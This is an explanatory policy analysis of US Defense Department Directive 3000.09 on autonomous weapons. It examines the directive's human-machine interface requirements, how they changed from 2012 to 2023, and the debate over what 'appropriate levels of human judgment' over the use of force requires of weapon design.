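# Human-Machine Interface Requirements in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

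## What the directive is and whom it addresses

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," is the US military's policy on weapons that find and attack targets partly or entirely without human help. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version on November 21, 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, which took effect on January 25, 2023. Both versions contain a few lines about the human-machine interface, meaning the displays, alerts, controls and procedures through which a person understands and directs a weapon. Those lines apply to every weapon the directive covers, from a missile that homes in on a target its operator chose to a drone that selects its own targets.

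### An order to the department itself

A directive is an internal order. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD Standards*, a set of drafting rules, a directive sets policy, assigns responsibility and delegates authority to the department's components, and it "mustn't contain procedures." The department has other kinds of document for finer detail, such as the instructions and manuals that the Department of Defense's *DoD Directives Program* (2012) also governs. This probably explains some of the brevity of the interface lines, since a directive is the wrong place to specify the size of a warning light. (Drafters do not seem to treat the rules of form as sacred, though. The same standards cap a directive at eight pages, and both versions of 3000.09 run well over.)

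The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds all of the department's component organizations, including the Secretary's own office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It assigns the design of an understandable interface to the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the heads of the defense agencies, whose organizations develop and buy weapons. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval. The directive does not address the company that builds the operator's console. The interface requirements reach that company through its contract, if the buying organization includes them.

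The directive covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 update, told reporters that it also does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, explained this as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. An interface may therefore take its basic shape in an experiment, before anyone has to check it against the directive.

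The directive's stated aim, largely unchanged since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the term also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The 2023 directive defines "failure" broadly, including coding errors, jamming and enemy decoys as well as "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction." If an operator misreads a screen and a friendly aircraft is lost as a result, that counts as a failure just as a software bug would. According to the glossary, minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk,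 since that could be done by never firing the weapon.

Horowitz called the 2023 version "not a major policy change," Breaking Defense (2023) reported on the day of its release. Breaking Defense also reported that, in a briefing for reporters that January, he attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, mentions that rule too, along with a decade of changes in the department and the world.

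A larger revision may be coming. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although a looser, general ten-year rule already applied to it. The deadline for the update was September 3. On August 13, the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text with no changes. The department appears to have published no revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

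### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, notes that technical sophistication matters much less.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may also track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person decides what to hit. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous, as were early versions of the Switchblade 600, an explosive drone from the American company AeroVironment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how operators largely piloted the drone themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, though it could keep chasing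 the selected target if the data link dropped.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone is the standard example. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radar signals. When it detects a match, it flies to the source and attacks. Whoever launches it decides where and when to send it but not which radar it will hit. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, so a weapon can meet this definition without machine learning.

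An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can fire without an operator's approval, but it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones roughly this way, with an "operator on the loop." But Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that in practice the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. By that account, militaries use a drone capable of operator-supervised autonomy as a semi-autonomous weapon.

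A missile battery defending an airfield, for example, might have two firing modes. In the first, which is semi-autonomous, the software tracks incoming aircraft and ranks them by threat, but nothing launches until the operator picks a track and presses a key. In the second, which is autonomous but operator-supervised, the battery fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless the operator stops it. The radar, missiles and crew are the same in both modes, but only in the second does the battery fire if the operator does nothing.

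The definitions overlap for a battery with both modes, because "autonomous" depends on what a weapon *can* do and "semi-autonomous" on what its users *intend* it to do. For review purposes, the 2023 directive classifies the battery by the modes the department intends to use, not by the switch's current setting. The semi-autonomous exemption from senior review (approval by top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding) covers a weapon only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A battery with both modes has to qualify for some other exemption or go through the review.

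A weapon's category can also become unclear without an operator changing its mode. The glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. An article in Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. A screen that labels the group "selected" would also be accurate at launch but misleading when the swarm arrives.

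### What the interface includes

The directive's glossary doesn't define "human-machine interface," so the term's meaning has to come from ordinary engineering use, where it covers more than a screen. In the imaginary battery, for example, the operator has one display and one control. The display shows each object the radar is tracking as a symbol, with the software's estimate of its identity beside it and the current firing mode along the top edge. The control is a hold-fire switch that stops further launches. The interface also includes the alarm that sounds when a new track appears and the checklist the crew follows to change modes.

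Suppose the operator thinks the battery is in its first mode when it is in the second. A track appears with the label "hostile." The operator has doubts and waits for more information, which would be cautious in the first mode, and the battery fires. Every component has worked as designed, but the result may be an unintended engagement.

The three interface clauses address this sort of mistake. They require the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. In the example, the operator had to know what each mode does, see which one was on, and have a quick and familiar way to stop the launch. A label in small type at the edge of the screen might satisfy a loose reading of the second clause, but it is harder to judge whether the label satisfies the first without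 testing it with trained operators.

These requirements apply to all three kinds of weapon. Even an operator who selects every target needs a good interface, because the operator relies on what the screen shows about those targets.

### The "human in the loop" misreading

The directive does not require a "human in the loop," someone who approves each attack, and does not contain the phrase. Many people, including senior officers, believe that it does require one. Gregory Allen collected examples of this mistake in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply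 wrong." Two months after Pelini's statement, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people and thought this was "well within our current policies."

The loop vocabulary comes from outside the directive. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" as a nickname for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. These nicknames are harmless as shorthand, but they mislead when "in the loop," the label for one permitted category, is treated as a rule for all of them. The 2023 text also allows the other two categories, some weapons after senior review and others, such as certain defenses against missile salvos, without it. Just Security argues that on a natural reading the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous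 weapons. That may well describe current approvals, but it is not a ban. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

Weapons that leave target selection to an operator do not need senior review, so program managers in a hurry have good reason to build them. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had tried to take a weapon through that review. Officers who had only seen operators select targets could reasonably have concluded that policy required it. Allen thought this mistake did harm, and described an officer responsible for counter-drone technology who believed policy forbade him to use autonomy in applications that the directive allows and exempts from senior review.

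The interface clauses require that the operator understand what the system is about to do, see what it is doing now, and know how to switch its functions on and off. They do not require an "approve" button, so a supervised weapon that fires without approval could meet them. A team that accepts the misreading might add such a button and consider the job done, even though the weapon could still fail the requirements if its screen is baffling.

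A program office, the team that manages a weapon's development and purchase, has five questions to answer. What exactly does the directive's text require? What human judgment is it meant to protect, since it never defines the "appropriate levels" it calls for? What should the engineers build? How can testers find out whether operators understand it? And who has to approve the result?

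## What the interface clauses say, and what changed between 2012 and 2023

Both versions of the directive put the three interface clauses in a single sentence. The sentence first states the purpose, that operators should be able to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets, and then lists what the interface has to do. The table below compares the 2012 and 2023 wording. Its last row shows a separate design requirement that the 2023 version added just before the interface clauses.

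| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "the interface between people and machines … shall" | "the human-machine interface … will" | Rewording |
| Understandability | "Be readily understandable to trained operators" | The same, plus "such as by clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which the system will perform | Adds an example |
| Feedback | "Provide traceable feedback on system status" | "Provide transparent feedback on system status" | Changes the kind of feedback |
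| Switching on and off | "Provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | Identical | None |
| Technologies and data sources | No such requirement | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Adds a duty |

Soon after the new version came out, Paul Scharre (2023) annotated it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, commented only on the changes he thought most significant and wrote nothing about the three interface clauses. This fits the department's view that the update was not a major change. That view is mostly fair for the interface wording, but a few small edits matter to anyone who has to show that a console complies.

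### "Shall" becomes "will"

The change from "shall" to "will" almost certainly didn't weaken the interface requirement, though a lawyer might read "shall" as a command and "will" as a prediction. Under the Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, a list of drafting rules from 2012, Pentagon drafters write "must" or "will" instead of "shall" for a required action. The 2012 directive followed that rule only in part. It used "shall" for the interface and, a few lines away, "will" for weapons testing, which is hard to read as optional.

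The convention applies only to the department's own policy documents, though. Defense specifications usually use "shall" for something a contractor has to deliver, so a program office that copies the 2023 sentence into a contract should probably change the verb back.

### Who does what

The longest addition concerns the division of work between operator and machine. It begins with "such as," so it is an example of an understandable interface and not a fourth requirement. A design team could argue that its interface is readily understandable without indicating this division, but that argument would go against the only example the drafters gave.

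Testers can also use the example by stopping an exercise at any moment and asking the operator what the system is about to do and what the operator has to do. In the imaginary missile battery described earlier, a label reading "AUTO" shows only the mode, so the operator has to remember the rest. A label reading "System fires at hostile tracks. Press HOLD to stop" gives both the system's next action and the operator's. With that label, the operator who waited for more information would have known that waiting meant letting the battery fire.

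The example appears only in the policy section. The military services' duty to design interfaces includes it through a cross-reference. The checklist that senior officials use before fielding repeats the older, shorter phrase about being readily understandable and has no cross-reference to the policy section, so a reviewer who works from the checklist alone could easily miss the example.

### From "traceable" to "transparent"

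Neither version defines "traceable" or "transparent." In ordinary engineering use, information is traceable if people can follow it back to its source. If the screen labels a track "hostile," for example, someone can find out which sensor and which rule produced the label, perhaps long afterwards. Transparent feedback lets the operator see what the system is doing at the time. On that reading, the 2023 edit removes the requirement that feedback be traceable to its source and adds a requirement that it show the operator what the system is doing.

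Other parts of the 2023 text make up for most of the loss. Technologies and data sources must now be auditable. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles, one of which is titled "Traceable." This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of an AI capability, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and documentation. Scharre notes that the 2012 text left unclear how the directive related to those principles. The drafters may have dropped "traceable" from the feedback clause because the word had since acquired this more specific meaning, but they have not publicly explained the edit.

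The 2023 revision may have weakened the case for recording the operator's display. After a friendly-fire incident, investigators want to know what the screen showed, second by second, and the 2012 phrase "traceable feedback" was a decent textual basis for requiring that record. Under the 2023 wording, a team could keep sensor logs and software records, call its data sources auditable, and never store what the operator saw.

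### Transparent, auditable and explainable

Only the change in the table's last row plainly creates a new duty. Scharre connects it to deep learning, the kind of AI that took off around 2012 and whose outputs are often hard to explain. But the duty applies to all technologies and data sources, so it also covers a battery that runs on hand-written rules.

The explainability clause helps the operator less than it seems to, because it requires explainability only to "relevant personnel," who may be engineers or testers. If an engineer can work out from the logs, after a week, why the software labeled an airliner as a missile, the technology is explainable to someone relevant, even though the operator who had ten seconds to decide got no explanation. The clause also requires only "appropriate" explainability, which depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The pre-fielding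 checklist doesn't repeat the clause. For weapons that use AI, the checklist has an item on the ethical principles that covers much of the same ground, but it has no equivalent for other weapons.

### Edits outside the clauses that change the operator's job

Some of the 2023 edits that matter most to a console designer are in other paragraphs. Both versions cover a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. The 2012 version required the weapon to stop or "seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement," while the 2023 version requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. Whether or not it was intended to, the change closes a loophole in the 2012 wording, which a weapon could satisfy by seeking input and then continuing without a reply.

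The 2023 text adds geographic area and other relevant constraints to these limits. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The interface would therefore need a way to enter the limits, a prompt when the weapon is about to exceed them, and a way to answer the prompt. None of these appear in the interface clauses. Scharre also says the 2023 text softens a requirement. The department's testing and training measures once had to "ensure" that weapons stay within the limits, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

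The 2023 directive also changed where a supervised defensive weapon can be located and still be exempt from senior review. The 2012 version exempted these weapons only when they were at the crewed base or vehicle they defended. As Scharre explains, that put people close enough to shut a malfunctioning weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked defenses located elsewhere. The people in charge of such a weapon may be unable to shut it down by hand, so the on-off procedures in the interface matter more than they did in 2012, even though their wording is the same.

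The 2023 directive also drops the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose and attack new targets if its link to the operator fails. The definitions now partly cover this case, since a weapon intended to choose its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode and no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous. However, the 2023 text has no direct replacement for the old design rule.

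### Does "system status" include the engagement?

The feedback clause covers "system status" but doesn't mention engagement status, meaning which target the weapon is attacking, how far the attack has progressed and whether the operator can still stop it. On the imaginary battery, a line reading "automatic mode, radar normal, six missiles left" reports system status but doesn't show that a seventh missile is already on its way to the aircraft at the edge of the screen.

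The text gives good grounds for reading feedback on system status as including feedback on engagements. The sentence is meant to help operators make informed decisions about "the engagement of targets," and feedback that omits the engagement serves that purpose badly. The 2023 example covers the actions the system will perform, and firing is surely the most important of these. The glossary defines "operating state" as a variable or vector "reflecting the status of the system," which is broad enough to include a value for "now attacking track 17."

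One objection to the broad reading is that the drafters used the word "engagement" throughout the directive and could have used it here. "Fire and forget" missiles are a bigger problem, because the interface clauses apply to them too, yet many send nothing back once launched. If system status always included the progress of the engagement, the department would have been breaking its own rule with ordinary missiles since 2012, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

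The most sensible reading probably depends on the type of weapon. An operator who can't see that an engagement has begun can make little use of the power to stop a supervised weapon, so the broader meaning seems right for these weapons. For a missile that nobody can recall, the clause may require feedback only up to launch. The text doesn't make this distinction, so a program office that wants engagement status on the screen should put it in its own requirements instead of relying on the clause.

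### Where else interfaces appear

Interfaces come up in five other places in the 2023 directive. All five were in the 2012 version too, in nearly the same words.

- Paragraph 1.2.a.(2)(b) requires "appropriate" interfaces and controls, in keeping with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the weapon. It adds a sense of proportion: the more harm a mistake could do, the more the interface has to do to prevent it.
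- Paragraph 2.9.b.(6) turns the three clauses into a duty of the organizations that develop weapons. It adds someone to hold responsible.
- Paragraph 4.1.d.(1) is part of the pre-fielding checklist for weapons that need senior review. Officials have to verify that the interface, together with the weapon's capabilities, doctrine, procedures and training, allows appropriate levels of human judgment. It adds a demand for a demonstration. But the demonstration covers the whole package, so good training could make up for a poor screen.
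- Paragraph 4.1.d.(5), on the same checklist, repeats the three clauses as a separate item. It also extends them to "system design," so a clear screen on top of a weapon with baffling behavior should not pass.
- The glossary's definition of failure, which includes faulty human-machine interaction, brings interface mistakes under the general duty to minimize failures. Because the definition covers "perceived" as well as actual loss of function, it arguably includes a display that wrongly convinces the crew that the radar is down.

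The verb at the head of the checklist also changed, from "ensure" in 2012 to "verify" in 2023, so senior officials now have to verify each item. "Verify" better describes what a reviewer can do with a finished weapon, and it implies that somebody has to produce evidence.

The checklist for the earlier review, before formal development, does not mention interfaces in either version. The omission seems odd, because a console is much easier to change before it is built. Reviewers could still raise the subject under an item on whether the design has the "necessary capabilities" for human judgment.

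A provision added in 2023 also covers interfaces, without naming them. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of these weapons that is not AI, which includes hold-fire switches, alarms and most of a display. This is probably the directive's best answer to the charge that its interface clauses are too vague, because it shows that the drafters expected someone to write the detail, although it doesn't show that anyone has.

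### What the text leaves out

The interface clauses contain no numbers, so they set no minimum time for an operator to make a decision. The directive does limit how long an engagement may last, but that limit applies to the weapon. A battery that detects and destroys a target in four seconds could comply with it while leaving its operator almost no time to think. The definition of a supervised weapon comes closest to a deadline, since the operator has to be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but how much time that allows depends on the weapon and the situation.

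The text also omits workload. It applies in the same way to an operator watching one launcher and an operator watching forty drones, although a display that works well for the first may be useless to the second. It does not set an acceptable error rate either. If one trained operator in twenty misreads the firing mode, the department could defend either calling the interface "readily understandable" or saying it is not. The 2023 version does provide for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," which Scharre expects to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be, but these apply to the performance of the autonomy, not of the person supervising it.

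The directive also does not mention alarms. A silent color change in the corner of a screen might meet its requirement for transparent feedback, and so might a siren that sounds so often that the crew turns it off.

The last gap, the lack of a technical standard for interfaces, is the hardest to excuse. The paragraph on hardware and software cites a department instruction for cybersecurity and Military Standard 882E for system safety, but nothing for interfaces and controls, the next item. The 2012 text also had a reference for information security and none for the interface. The 2023 revision added the safety standard but left the interface item unchanged. A directive has to be short, which is a fair reason to leave out decision times and alarm volumes, but citing a technical standard would have added only half a line.

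### Which text is in force

The interface clauses have had only two published wordings, one in the 2012 directive and one in the 2023 version. The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to the 2012 directive on May 8, 2017, but it did not alter these clauses. The accompanying summary describes the changes as administrative, covering organizational titles and references. It does not mention that Change 1 also removed an expiry clause. Under that clause, the directive would have lapsed on November 21, 2022, unless the department reissued it, canceled it or certified it as current within five years of publication. If the clause had remained and the department had not certified the directive, the interface requirements would have been out of force for about two months, until the 2023 version took effect.

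NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, does not mention interfaces. But the new version has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy that military AI be "controllable," which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Monitoring outcomes goes further than receiving feedback on system status. Adding it to the interface clauses would largely settle the question of engagement status. The revisers would not have to add it, because the definition does not specify who does the monitoring, and an analyst who studies strike video the next morning might satisfy it. The same policy also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and an official could see a demanding interface test as one.

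A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and requested answers by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons into causing harm, and what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit such incidents to make the United States lose its overseas bases, whether allies had been briefed, and who was working on civilian harm. None of the questions is about interfaces, though the one on friendly fire comes closest, since misreading a display can lead an operator to shoot down a friendly aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

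Gallego had no reply when he spoke to reporters the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The article also quotes a Defense Department official, who said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop." That statement repeats the old misreading of the directive, even though the department was supposed to be rewriting the text. Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to care about reliable weapons.

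Outside proposals for the revision have mostly concerned definitions. Just Security asked the Pentagon to plan for weapons that are part of a network of connected platforms, and CSIS would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Either idea would change what the interface clauses require without changing their wording. "System status" might then have to include the condition of the software that recommended the target, which could be running on a server in another country.

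Three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a revision. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new drone command on December 2 and did not mention a revision. This is weak evidence because the article is about another subject. The department could also have finished a revision without publishing it, though it cleared both earlier versions for public release. For now, anyone who writes requirements or judges compliance should use the 2023 wording. They should also record the version date, because annual reviews could change the clauses while a console is still in development.

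## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks of a design

The interface clauses support a broader rule just before them. Paragraph 1.2.a of the 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase is undefined, but a program office has to know what it means because that judgment determines what the interface must show, to whom and when.

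The directive's wording makes the requirement a little clearer. A design has to *allow* judgment, so the rule concerns what the weapon makes possible, not how carefully an operator thinks in a particular case. The rule covers commanders as well as operators, so the person exercising judgment may be far from the console. The judgment is over the use of force, which is different from steering the weapon.

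### Where the phrase came from

By 2009, weapon designers were asking the Secretary of Defense's office how much autonomy they were allowed to build, according to Robert Work, deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017, in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The department answered with the 2012 directive, which a working group wrote after studying how the department had used autonomy and might use it in future. That study probably explains why the drafters set no fixed level of human judgment. Navy ships had carried guns with an automatic firing mode since 1980, and a rule that a person must approve every shot would have outlawed that mode.

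According to the legal scholar Dan Saxon in *A human touch* (2016), the directive's drafters defined autonomous weapons by the ability to select and engage targets because they wanted to focus on lethality, the function where human judgment and the law of armed conflict both apply. On that account, "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to decisions about whom or what to attack, not to functions such as a drone flying itself home.

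The 2023 revision of the directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Scharre wrote that a change would have been "very significant," because the phrase was central to the US position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase was deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

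### The official reading

The fullest public explanation of the phrase is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva. It describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term." The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and settings, and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper interprets the 2012 directive, but the Congressional Research Service was still using the paper to explain current policy in March 2026.

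US officials also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves each recommended strike by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment." Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the situation. Even a machine that takes control away from a person can carry out that person's intentions. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

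The judgment can also come before launch. Horowitz (2025) describes the standard as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he imagines an air-to-air missile used where jamming blocks communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts the authorization and the launch as human judgment, just as they would be for an older radar-guided missile. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight, because ground combat involves many different targets and circumstances.

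If the decision happens before launch, the most important interface may be a planning screen that someone used an hour earlier in another building, and a team that tests only the firing console could miss it.

### A ship's defensive gun

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track. He finds human judgment both in a commander's decision to authorize the gun's use to protect the ship and in the operator's decision to change modes.

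On this reading, the interface mainly has to support the decision to switch to automatic mode. Before switching, the operator needs to see what is approaching, what the gun will treat as a target, and whether a friendly or civilian aircraft is within range. Afterwards, the operator needs to see that the mode is on and know how to turn it off. Work stresses the importance of returning quickly to human control in the larger Aegis and Patriot air defense systems when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

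A stricter reading would require a person to control each engagement through an approve or veto button for each target. Four missiles arriving together at 300 meters per second would cover the last 3 kilometers in ten seconds. An operator handling them one at a time would have 2.5 seconds for each, including reading the screen, and would end up giving the reflexive approval that the US paper describes.

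Critics of the directive do not insist on such a button for this kind of weapon. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), puts the Phalanx among automatic defenses that follow preprogrammed steps in a structured environment. The two groups did not want their proposed ban to cover it. Both sides of the debate can therefore accept a gun that fires without approval for each shot, at least when it is shooting at missiles.

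### A long-range loitering munition

They disagree about weapons that search for targets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. Work reports that it could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. Whoever launched it would choose the search area but not the individual target.

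The US government considers this kind of use potentially lawful. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), another paper for the Geneva talks, accepts that a weapon may attack targets its operator did not know about when activating it, but the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. According to the paper, the information used to estimate that harm should include the presence of civilians in the area while the weapon is operating, how well the weapon selects military targets, how many such targets are likely to be there, and how effective any precautions are.

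That list is practically a specification for the planning screen, although the paper doesn't present it as one. A commander who can see only a map and a launch button cannot make the judgment that the official reading relies on. The screen should also show how old the information is, because it can quickly become outdated.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an earlier weapon that Work describes, shows how quickly the search area grows with delay. If the missile found no ship at the expected location, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The radius of that area is the ship's top speed multiplied by the time elapsed. For a ship that can make 30 knots, the radius is 15 nautical miles after half an hour, and the area is about 700 square nautical miles, rising to about 2,800 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area and, very roughly, the number of other vessels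 the missile might come across.

Information can also become outdated for political reasons. The 2018 paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander authorizes an attack but before the weapon strikes. Even if the weapon hits the authorized target, the engagement may count as unintended. A munition that circles for hours without a data link cannot receive news of a ceasefire. The official reading allows judgment before launch, but the possibility of a later ceasefire gives designers a reason to add a data link or a short time limit. The 2020 commentaries mention monitoring and self-deactivation among the precautions that may be feasible.

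Human Rights Watch (2018) called for "meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets." This would probably require the LOCAAS munition to send an image of each possible target to an operator and wait for an answer. The operator would need a live picture, an indication of how much time is left, and a way to approve or abort. If jamming cut the link, the munition would have to hold its fire. Work notes that a data link would have raised the cost of LOCAAS and created new vulnerabilities.

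The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. The decision is evidence of restraint, but it is little evidence of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Instead, Work connects it to the requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within the time its commander intended.

### Designing for interdependence

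Saxon compares the directive's standard with "coactive design," also known as human-machine interdependence. Engineers who take this approach assume that the human and the machine will need each other's help, rather than permanently dividing the work into human tasks and machine tasks. They ask what each must see of the other's work, what it must be able to predict, and how it can redirect the other.

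The interface clauses come close to this. Status feedback lets the operator see what the machine is doing, the 2023 example about who performs which actions helps the operator predict what it will do, and the on-off procedures let the operator redirect it crudely. However, the clauses do not require the machine to detect when it needs the operator's help, for instance by flagging a track that might be an airliner. A coactive version of the ship's gun might fire at obvious missiles and hold the doubtful track for the operator. The judgment standard permits this design, but it could also permit an ordinary automatic mode that treats every track alike.

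Coactive design works less well for a munition without a communications link, because the operator and the munition cannot support each other after launch. Any support between them has to happen during planning.

Saxon predicts that the speed of autonomous technology and the pressure for military advantage will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant." The gun is an example of how this could happen. As attacks get faster, the operator stops deciding on each shot and decides only whether to switch on the automatic mode, and eventually a standing order may keep that mode on. An order given a week ago involves little judgment about the aircraft approaching now, even though, as a defender of the official reading could point out, a commander gave it.

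### The charge that almost anything could pass

The strongest case against the phrase is that "appropriate" has no definition, and the factors meant to give it meaning can also be used to lower the level of human judgment. Within days of the first directive, Charli Carpenter wrote in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that the phrase "leaves a lot open to interpretation," especially as people were still arguing over whether humans are worse than machines at deciding when to shoot. If humans are worse, someone could argue that the appropriate level of human judgment is close to zero. The 2018 paper lends that argument some support, since US officials expected better engineering to create more situations in which autonomy is more appropriate than manual control.

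Then there is the freedom to put the judgment before launch. Somebody launches every weapon, and somebody usually authorized the mission. Work proposed that the standard is met whenever a weapon's attack is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack." Taken alone, this test would excuse almost any console. (Work does add, in a separate principle, that the people responsible need sufficient information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings.)

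Finally, the department judges its own designs. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch objected that the revised directive still did not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and longtime critic of the policy, has complained that although officials have to certify that a weapon meets the standard, the directive identifies no weapon that could not meet it. Horowitz agrees that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, but he considers this a virtue. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) drew a similar conclusion about the revision.

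Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, read the original directive as an effort to calm public concern and block restrictions on robotic weapons. But he acknowledged that timing might be the only connection between the directive and the report calling for a ban, which had come out a few days earlier. Even a rule written for public relations could still bind the people who have to follow it.

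Work's view is harder to dismiss because he supports these weapons and used to be the Pentagon's second-highest official. He wrote that more guidance was needed because "existing policies are not specific enough," and cited the judgment phrase as an example of "very broad guidance."

### Would a fixed level be better?

Defenders of the phrase reply that any fixed level would be wrong for many weapons. Work gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles, each of which finds its own target within seconds. If a person had to watch each munition and permit or abort its attack, a single bomb would need 40 operators. Commanders might respond by using unguided weapons, which need no such supervision but are more likely to hit the wrong thing. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, took a similar view in 2012 on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He and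 his colleague Matthew Waxman thought it unwise to cut off development at an arbitrary point when nobody could predict how the technology would develop, and preferred to let standards evolve.

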